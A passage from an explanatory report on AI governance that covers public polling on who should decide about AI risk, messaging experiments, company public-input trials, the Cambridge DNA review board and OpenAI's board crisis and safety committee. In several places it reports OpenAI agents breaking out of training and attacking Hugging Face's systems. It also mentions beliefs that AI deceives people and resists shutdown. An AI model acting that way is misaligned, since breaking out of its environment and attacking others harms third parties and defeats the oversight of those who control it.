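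The public's fears also differ from the company leaders'. Quinnipiac asked adults which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

Questions about speed give more consistent results. In a poll by The Associated Press and the research center NORC, published in October 2026, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans chose "too fast". Quinnipiac gave respondents four options for what American companies should do, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans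 wanted to slow development but not stop it, which is close to what Dario Amodei and Sam Altman were asking for in the same month.

### Who should inspect, block and decide

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about powers that outsiders might have over AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% would make companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, 89% would require an independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a risky system. But only 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety. 16% would leave the decision to the companies, and 35% were not sure.

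Support falls as the outsider's power grows, partly because of how the questions were asked. People could answer "not sure" about the final say, whereas everyone either supported or opposed disclosure and review. Among those who took a side on the final say, three in four chose the government, not far below the 80% who would let it block a system.

Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a 2025 Gallup survey in which 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, 48% wanted the government to do it and 37% wanted each company to do it. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government and 53% chose companies working together, but only 16% would let each company write its own. Many people evidently accept a role for the industry but object to a company being accountable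 only to itself.

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, commissioned a survey on whether and how to develop advanced AI. Between September 29 and October 5, 2025, the polling firm Bryson Gillette asked 2,000 adults who should decide about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI as defined here, and about "superhuman" AI. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) lists the same top three for both: international scientific organizations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organizations. Technology companies came fourth. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that about half of adults favored one of the two kinds of scientific organization.

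RAND researchers asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*). The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked either a partnership of several countries or one between government and business. Respondents chose each of these more often than the US government or private firms.

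Sargent and colleagues interpret "none of the above" as having no opinion, but it could equally mean distrust of everyone on the list. The list left out independent experts, who do well in other surveys. The question was also about who should run the systems, not who should regulate them. A person might want a company to run a power station and still want a public inspector to have access to it.

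Three more surveys set the companies against other candidates:

- The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, asked 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 to choose between safety standards led by the government and standards led by companies. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the result as 62% to 24%.
- Fathom, an organization that works on AI governance, asked in the spring of 2026 whether decisions should be shared or left to companies. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that 53% wanted to share them and 35% would leave them to companies.
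- Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI. In Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, the technology industry came first with 28%, ahead of state governments with 26%, Congress with 24% and the president with 11%.

| Survey | Question | For the companies | For the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Who has the final say in a safety dispute? | 16% | 49%, government |
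| Vigers and Lall | Who should write the rules? (several answers allowed) | 16%, each company for itself | 54%, government |
| AI Policy Institute | Who should lead on safety standards? | 24% | 62%, government |
| Fox News | Who should oversee AI? | 28% | 61%, any branch or level of government |
| Fathom | Should companies decide, or share decisions? | 35% | 53%, share them |

Support for leaving decisions to the companies never rises much above a third, although the polls differ in their samples, dates and questions. This is the firmest result in the polling on who should decide.

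Surveys rarely offer journalists as a choice. Bryson Gillette included "independent technology journalists" when it asked whom people trusted most for guidance on AI safety. They were among the leading answers, after university researchers, international bodies and nonprofit researchers, while one person in five trusted nobody. This supports a role for journalists in informing people, but it isn't evidence for or against a stronger role.

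Many people who want somebody to check AI companies may not be eager to take part themselves. Fathom asked respondents to rate twenty principles for a good future with AI. Child safety came first, with 90% calling it very important. Only 43% said the same of community input in AI decisions, which ranked near the bottom.

### Trust and authority

Fathom also asked whom people trusted to govern AI. Independent experts came first with 71%, followed by technology companies with 61%, federal agencies with 51% and elected officials with 37%. People trusted companies more than the government but still didn't want them to decide alone. Both views can be consistent, because trusting a body's competence is different from wanting to give it authority. A passenger may believe that an airline's mechanics know more about its planes than any government inspector does, yet not want the airline to make the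 final decision on whether a plane may fly.

Many Americans don't trust the government to regulate AI. In a 2025 Ipsos survey of 30 countries, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed. In a Pew survey the same year, 44% trusted the government to regulate AI effectively and 47% didn't. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. Some of these people must still want it to regulate AI, because the large majorities who support federal action exceed the share who trust the government.

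Fathom's 61% for technology companies is much higher than the figures in other polls. Quinnipiac found that only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 45% had none at all. In the Gallup and Bentley survey, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly. The campaign group Demand Progress asked 2,257 likely voters in late 2025 whether they trusted companies to "adequately prioritize safety". Only 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans did, according to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*. "Technology companies" brings to mind firms whose phones and search engines people use every day, while the other questions focus on AI executives or safety.

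Warning the public about AI has not clearly made leaders more trusted. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34, 76% did not trust Amodei to act responsibly on AI. About 70% said the same of Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI’s biggest names*. But 35% trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft and 65% distrusted him, which leaves nobody undecided. If respondents had to judge people they had barely heard of, the small differences between the names mean little.

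Many people also doubt the companies' motives for requesting regulation. Verasight found that 43% thought the industry's proposed rules were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15% saw both motives equally and 33% couldn't say. Many respondents thus share David Sacks's suspicion of regulatory capture, but few seem to share the conclusion he draws from it, since respondents overwhelmingly wanted disclosure and outside review.

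### How the choices steer the answers

The answer options affected the Fox News result, where the industry came first only because supporters of government were split among three choices. Bryson Gillette's list had the opposite effect, since it offered two kinds of scientific organization and both finished near the top. The CNBC survey gave young Americans one option for the federal government and one for an independent expert body, and they split almost evenly, 40% to 36%.

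The AI Policy Institute measured this effect directly by asking voters about a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Most of the support for the ban disappeared when voters had a milder option.

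People are more likely to say they support an idea when a survey doesn't ask them to choose between it and an alternative. Bryson Gillette's survey let respondents support more than one approach to developing AI. Among those who work in AI, 52% supported unrestricted development, but slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so some must have supported both.

Support also depends on what people would have to give up. Fathom found that 83% of respondents wanted to slow the development of AGI until the risks were better understood. But when asked to choose between international coordination on AGI and full American control over the country's own AI, only 49% chose coordination, while 41% chose national control. Most Republicans who chose a side preferred national control. Support for international coordination is much weaker than support for slowing down, which is a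 problem for anyone who wants to slow the race by treaty.

### Sponsors and uncertain respondents

Many of these polls come from organizations with a position on the issue. The AI Policy Institute favors caution and recruited its respondents from opt-in panels. Fathom concludes from its poll that independent experts should have a meaningful role in AI oversight. Demand Progress was campaigning to let states regulate AI when it published its figures.

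Pollsters who are not campaigning also find that the public favors caution, so the caution in campaign groups' polls is not just a product of their sponsorship. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Eight in ten voters told Fox News they favored a careful approach, and 86% in the Quinnipiac poll would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. Support was no higher in the AI Policy Institute's poll, where 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation.

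What pollsters tell respondents may have more influence on answers to harder questions. Before asking who should decide about superhuman AI, Bryson Gillette told respondents that many researchers believe such AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. It also mentioned enormous benefits. Most people know little about either claim and would probably rely on what the pollster told them.

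*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, shows how little Americans know about AI. While 59% said they understood the basics of how it works, respondents on average correctly judged only 48% of twelve statements about it. People who used AI daily were much more confident but scored just 49%. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge a particular model's safety, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion.

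Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and found that 71% of the best-informed group opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45% of the least informed. The least informed were also the most likely to want technology companies to decide. These results suggest that ignorance alone doesn't explain the public's fear. But respondents scored higher if they said that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown. People who believe those things will naturally worry more, so the test partly measured worry.

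### Legitimacy and the size of the risk

These surveys support the premise that most of the people exposed to the risk have not agreed to it, which is part of the argument that companies should not decide alone. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast has not agreed to the present speed. Using an AI product does not amount to agreement either, just as using electricity does not mean approving the design of every nuclear reactor. So although a defender of the companies could cite the 72% of adults in the Rutgers survey who had used a major AI tool, that figure does not show consent.

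Polls cannot show how the public would decide a real case. People can approve of "independent experts" without knowing who would appoint and pay them or whether a company could ignore them, and might like the idea less once they knew. An answer given in a few seconds is also not a considered judgment, so some researchers have had citizens study and discuss AI before asking for their views.

The surveys also provide almost no evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. The public has no separate source of knowledge about it, and much of what people have heard comes from the leaders whose warnings are in question. Quinnipiac published its 73% figure less than three weeks after heavy news coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. The similar result from July 2023 came two months after the leaders signed their statement on extinction. Treating such polls as additional evidence would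 partly count the leaders' warnings twice.

Finally, most of these respondents were American, and people elsewhere have different views of who should be in charge. In the Ipsos survey, an average of 54% across the 30 countries trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, and 81% did in Singapore. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. If the US government took the decision away from the companies, most Americans would support it, but much of the world would still not trust it to decide.

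## Experiments on warnings and trials of citizen panels

Experiments can test whether a warning changes people's minds, at least during the minutes or hours an experiment lasts. Companies and public bodies have also asked small groups of ordinary people to help propose rules for AI, though mostly on matters far from the catastrophes that AI leaders warn about.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

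Critics such as Lennard suspect that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested for this effect in three online experiments with 10,800 people.

The two political scientists, at the University of Zurich, randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would react to the content and not the tone.

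In their first study, in February 2024, Hoes and Gilardi asked 3,000 Americans what AI was capable of causing. They then realized that "capable" could mean either how likely an outcome was or how bad it would be. So in May they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened. In June they put all of these questions to another 4,800 Americans. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating.

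| What people rated | Scale | Study | Effect | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | Yes |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | No |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Yes |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | No |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | No |
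| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | Just short |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | No |

The correction is needed because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests a few results will look significant by chance.

If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the figures for immediate harm should be negative, but only one is. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less, though the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The larger third study did not reproduce this result. Participants in every group of that study also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

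This is good evidence against the claim that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. It also shows that a few headlines have little effect, since a rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is 7% of the scale's range.

But attending to two problems at once is harder for a legislature than for a person. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Lennard's complaint was largely about what executives avoid discussing, which no survey of readers can test. In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

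### Longer warnings

Longer texts seem to have larger effects. In an experiment in May 2024, Americans who read a mock news article of about 400 words on the risks of AI were 0.67 points less supportive of its further development, on a seven-point scale, than people who read only a definition. Their support for federal regulation was 0.21 points higher. An article of similar length about AI's benefits increased support for development without reducing support for regulation. The negative article covered topics such as jobs, medical care and surveillance, so warnings of extinction may not have the same effect.

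Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing AI leaders' warnings in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They mainly tested whether people think differently about AI after reading that it "thinks" or "decides", and this wording made little difference among 718 participants. Another 97 participants read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and were less confident that testing can make AI safe.

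Hou and colleagues measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a real change with how well they fit no change. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, and both count as very strong evidence. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because participants answered different questions about testing before and after reading. If the later questions tended to produce more pessimistic answers, confidence would appear to fall whatever people had read. The result for losing control of AI was inconclusive, which is surprising because the reading was about catastrophe. Participants did not hold developers more responsible for harm than before.

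If the effect on safety testing is real, the companies' warnings that AI is dangerous may make their tests less reassuring. This is awkward because they cite those tests as a reason they should be allowed to continue.

A live event can apparently move people further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a discussion at Harvard of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development leads to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Among self-described experts, nobody raised it and 20% lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend and was already far more worried than the public, and there was no comparison group, so the results are weak evidence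 of how anyone else would react. Still, the event mainly moved people who were new to the subject, which suggests that a citizen panel's view could depend a good deal on who briefs it.

### Messages and messengers

Some advocates of regulation have concluded that warnings of extinction are a poor way to win support. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al. 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs and children did best. Of the six themes, existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

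Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological explanations, including that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test shows only that other messages were more compelling than the one about extinction. A message can rank last and still move people, and the test had no control group that saw no messages, so it can't show whether this one did. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk, so they had a practical reason to find out what works but no obvious reason to want the extinction message to fail.

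The research firm Engagious tested warnings from AI company leaders in dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each passage. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In July, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, the script replaced these warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken out and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of the incident, many were horrified, and they stopped dismissing future dangers as scaremongering.

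The firm did not assign people to the two scripts at random, and it changed other passages between the rounds. The August script also included an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some skeptics more receptive. Still, ordinary listeners seem to have found a documented incident more convincing than a claim from someone with a stake in the matter. Participants in the first round supported all six proposed safety measures, such as mandatory incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The case for outside checks may therefore depend less on the leaders' warnings than the leaders' critics assume.

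Hardly any experiments have given people the same warning from a company head and from an independent scientist. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) covers a similar experiment. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about a risk from AI. The post came from one of six sources, including AI companies, scientists, governments and traditional media. Participants rated how credible it was and how much they feared AI. The published data set contains their raw answers but no analysis. Only about 106 people saw a post from each source, so the experiment could miss modest differences.

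Scientists may have less of an advantage than expected. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* finds that Americans view AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, and worry most about unintended consequences of their work. Some of that distrust might extend to AI researchers at universities, although universities do well in polls about whom people trust on AI safety.

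### What the companies asked the public

Since 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each asked members of the public how AI systems should behave.

| Trial | Who took part | Their task | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | Ten teams that OpenAI picked from nearly 1,000 applicants, each with its own participants | Try out ways for the public to set rules for AI | Set up a team to build on the ideas |
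| Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population by age, sex, income and region | Propose rules for a chatbot and vote on other people's | Trained a research model on the rules |
| Meta's Community Forum, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | Discuss how chatbots should treat their users | Published the results as advice to itself |
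| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Rank possible answers to sensitive requests | Adopted some changes to its rules and set others aside |

None of these trials bound the company. OpenAI supported the 2023 experiments with grants of $100,000 each and said it did not intend them to be binding at that stage.

Anthropic ran its trial with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. Participants could vote on one another's suggestions, and the organizers turned the ones with broad support into a constitution, a written set of principles that a company uses to train its model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public's version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. A model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than one trained on the company's and did about as well on language and mathematics.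 Anthropic later added one principle from the public's version, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude models.

Meta held its forum with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which has people read balanced briefing material, talk in small groups and question experts before they give their opinions. Most participants accepted chatbots that act like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know about it. Rose, who worked on Meta's program, writes that it has since grown into a consortium of companies.

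OpenAI has given the fullest account of how a company goes from public opinion to rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), the rules are the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI chose requests on which reasonable people might disagree, generated four possible answers to each, and asked participants to rank the answers and explain their choices. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests, but none commented on the Spec itself. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

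An AI model then ranked the same answers using the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements mostly concerned political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and another AI process turned these disagreements into proposed amendments, which OpenAI's internal reviewers accepted, postponed or rejected. The reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product plans and dangers that individual rankings would not reveal, such as mass political manipulation. OpenAI was less likely to change its more fundamental rules.

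OpenAI admits that it did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they meant, and that a largely automated process may not be legitimate enough. The 80% figure measures only agreement with one model's reading of the Spec, on requests that OpenAI had selected.

In a later explanation of the Spec, OpenAI presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how AI is used and how its behavior is shaped. That claim is broad for a study of how a chatbot should answer awkward questions. OpenAI did not ask participants whether it should train a more powerful model, how much risk of catastrophe would be acceptable, or who should be able to stop a release. Anthropic and Meta did not ask these questions in their trials either. All of these trials dealt with how models behave once a company has decided to build them, and on the five levels of participation,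 they went no further than advice.

Chatbot answers are a reasonable place for citizen panels to start, because ordinary people can judge them without training, the material is not secret, and mistakes are easy to reverse. But these features also make the trials a poor guide to how a panel would handle a decision about catastrophic risk.

### The Cambridge board

Half a century ago, Cambridge, Massachusetts, gave a panel of laypeople a question much closer to that kind of decision. By the mid-1970s biologists had learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique known as recombinant DNA, and some feared that an altered microbe might escape and cause disease. Scientists debated precautions among themselves at Asilomar in California in 1975. The following year, Harvard's plan for a new laboratory brought the dispute to the Cambridge City Council.

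After two public hearings, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the more dangerous experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, had sorted the experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 for the safest to P4 for the most hazardous, and the moratorium covered P3 and P4. The council also asked for an Experimentation Review Board to study the danger.

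The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. Some people wanted a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens. Sullivan (1976) told the council that he had rejected this because it would set up antagonistic positions on the board. He appointed nine residents, none of them research scientists, although several worked in public health. They included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a structural engineer, a physician and a nun who worked at a hospital. Sullivan did not select them at random, so by modern standards the board was a weak example of descriptive representation.

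Over about four months the members heard scientists from both sides, visited laboratories and staged a mock trial in which the advocates questioned each other. The council extended the moratorium while they worked. According to The Harvard Crimson, the board recommended in January 1977 that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards, many of them taken from other groups' reports. Matthew Meselson and George Wald, Harvard biologists on opposite sides of the dispute, praised the board's work. Wald, who opposed the research, said the board had been "highly successful" in educating itself.

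The council put the recommendations into law the next month. The ordinance went further than the federal guidelines. For example, it required each institution's safety committee to include a representative of the laboratory technicians, and it required special training for people who did the work. It also banned P4 experiments in the city. A permanent citizens' group, the Cambridge Biohazards Committee, took over supervision, and in December 1977 three former board members advised it to begin with a broad review (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

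The feared epidemics never came, NIH later relaxed its rules, and Cambridge became a center of the biotechnology industry. In hindsight, the moratorium arguably delayed useful research for half a year to guard against a small danger. But nobody knew in 1976 that the danger was small, and the laypeople did not respond to the uncertainty by banning everything. Their record is some evidence that ordinary citizens can follow a technical dispute without panicking.

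The board could only advise, but its advice mattered because the council could turn it into law and had stopped the riskier experiments until the board reported. No AI company has paused training to hear from a public panel.

Other conditions were easier than they would be for AI. Federal scientists had already divided the experiments into four levels, so the board could accept one and refuse another, whereas AI companies do not agree on where their danger thresholds lie. The research was open to inspection, and Harvard could not have hidden a forbidden experiment for long in a city with many biologists who opposed it. The council mainly had to protect people near the laboratories, who were its voters. If a city stopped a training run today, its residents would be just as exposed to a model trained elsewhere.

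### Panels on the pace of AI

Citizen panels on AI outside the companies have mostly covered a broad range of issues. In French-speaking Switzerland, organizers surveyed 734 residents and, from those who were interested, picked 40 who varied in age, education and political interest, according to EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master*. Over two weekends the group produced 20 proposals centered on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*. A smaller group convened by Project Save the World spent five weeks on the risks of AI and agreed on its recommendations by consensus. The list begins with data centers' energy and water use, followed by unemployment. Panels that can choose their own priorities may well start with present harms, as the participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments did.

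The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a standing assembly for the United Kingdom. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI calls for citizens' deliberation to be central to international negotiations.

Less than two weeks after Amodei called for pacing, Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, proposed a panel on the question that divides the companies. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) argues for an assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and help slow the development of dangerous AI. It would be independent of both the laboratories and national governments. This would answer the objection that American voters should not decide for the world, and it would prevent any company from steering the agenda. But the Cambridge board was effective because it had a government's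 backing. An assembly independent of every government would need some governments to enforce its decisions, or companies willing to follow them.

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a panel of 100 randomly selected Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing on AI. The panel would choose three constitutions for AI models from candidates written by laboratories, research groups and members of the public who had gathered 100,000 signatures. A company could ignore the choice but would then lose access to federal contracts. A federal testing center would check the candidates for undue risks and could recall the panel if AI changed quickly.

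This goes well beyond the company trials, because a company that refused would lose money. But the government's leverage would depend on how much the companies wanted its business, and a laboratory could keep a model that wasn't covered for its own use. Frazier considers constitutions very effective at guiding models, while OpenAI's chief scientist has warned that training on written principles can fail in unfamiliar situations. A company could therefore adopt the panel's constitution in good faith and still train a model that does not follow it.

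## Boards, trusts and councils meant to protect the public

Some AI companies have gone beyond asking the public for advice and given outsiders a formal role in governing the company. These outsiders' official powers have ranged from commenting on projects to firing the chief executive, but how far they could use them depended on whether staff, investors and founders would accept it.

### Google's advisory council

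In March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on the ethics of AI. Google chose all eight members, who included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former American diplomat William Burns, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, who ran the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year, and it could only advise Google.

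Google's council never met. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti withdrew within days, and more than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her statements about transgender people and immigration. On April 4, nine days after announcing the council, Google dissolved it and said it would find other ways to hear outside opinions.

A company that chooses advisers to represent the public also decides which parts of the public are heard, and people who dislike the choice have little reason to accept the result. Google's council had no charter or money of its own, so the company could abolish it with a blog post. The episode is poor evidence of how outside advisers behave, because the council ended before its members gave any advice.

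### The board that fired Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board had much more power. It chose its own members and controlled the for-profit subsidiary that built and sold the models. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, its directors had no duty to increase investors' profits, under a structure Altman had helped design. On the five levels of participation, this board could decide, because it could hire and fire the chief executive.

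In November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On November 17 Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

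Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's main investor, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Many of them held valuable equity, which the crisis put at risk. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. Altman returned as chief executive five days after he was fired. Toner and McCauley resigned from the board, Sutskever lost his seat, and D'Angelo stayed.

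People still disagree about why the board acted. Many observers assumed that the directors feared a dangerous model. Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for part of those five days, denied that they had acted over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman, that they had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal.

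On a podcast that May, Toner said that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Sutskever later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI about a long memo in which he had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Gioino reports that former directors also testified about being misled. The jury ruled against Musk in May 2026, but it was deciding his claims against the company, not whether the board had been right to fire Altman.

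These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A board that cannot rely on what the chief executive tells it about safety has a safety problem, even if its members are not worried about any particular model. But Toner made this case in detail only six months later, too late to affect the outcome. During the five days when it could have, employees were deciding whether to follow a board that would not tell them what Altman had done.

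### The ice cream precedent

The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral candidate Idan Reiter think boards like this tend to defeat their own purpose. Their paper, as Gioino describes it, compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would choose its own successors and could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission.

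In 2021 that board refused to renew the license of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Counterboycotts and lawsuits followed, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever, and its shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company permanent rights to sell the ice cream, against the board's wishes. Unilever later spun off its ice cream business.

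Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors thought they could not trust Altman to run the company safely. He still runs it, and they and several leading safety researchers have left. Fried says the directors hurt investors and their own cause, but does not say they acted badly.

Unilever's shares also suffered from its unpopular bid for GSK's consumer health business in January 2022, so the ice cream dispute cannot explain the whole fall. Nobody knows how OpenAI would have developed if the board had done nothing. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had guardians who could override investors, the third being Anthropic. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they do show that a legal right to decide has little effect if the people who must carry out the decision refuse.

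### OpenAI's safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must legally weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls it. The change needed the cooperation of two elected officials, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, because they can go to court to protect a charity's assets. They agreed not to object on several conditions:

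- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings.
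- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors must have no seat on the company's board.

These conditions are stronger than OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which the committee and the full board could delay a release. The committee can now block a release. The second condition is also unusual, because directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance its purpose against profit.

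However, the committee can use its clearest veto, the power to stop a release, only late in a model's development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were still in training and testing, so that veto would not have applied to them, though the committee can also review how OpenAI develops its models.

OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who studies AI safety, became its chair. Paul Christiano joined in 2026. He once led alignment research at OpenAI, was among the first trustees at Anthropic, and in 2023 put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He understands the technical problem and takes the danger seriously, but he is only one member of the committee.

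Fried doubts that the new structure has solved the old problem. He says Altman chose the current board, nearly all of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and they are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He expects no drama from the present members but asks what less congenial successors might do. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the terms if its structure made it hard to list on the stock market. The same facts may give members of the public the opposite worry, that people who sit on both boards will rarely use one to restrain the other.

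The closest thing to a test of the committee's power came in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems publicly explained the decision, and the company did not present it as a veto by the committee. The case shows that OpenAI can choose to hold back a model, but not that the committee can force it to.

### How Anthropic's trust works

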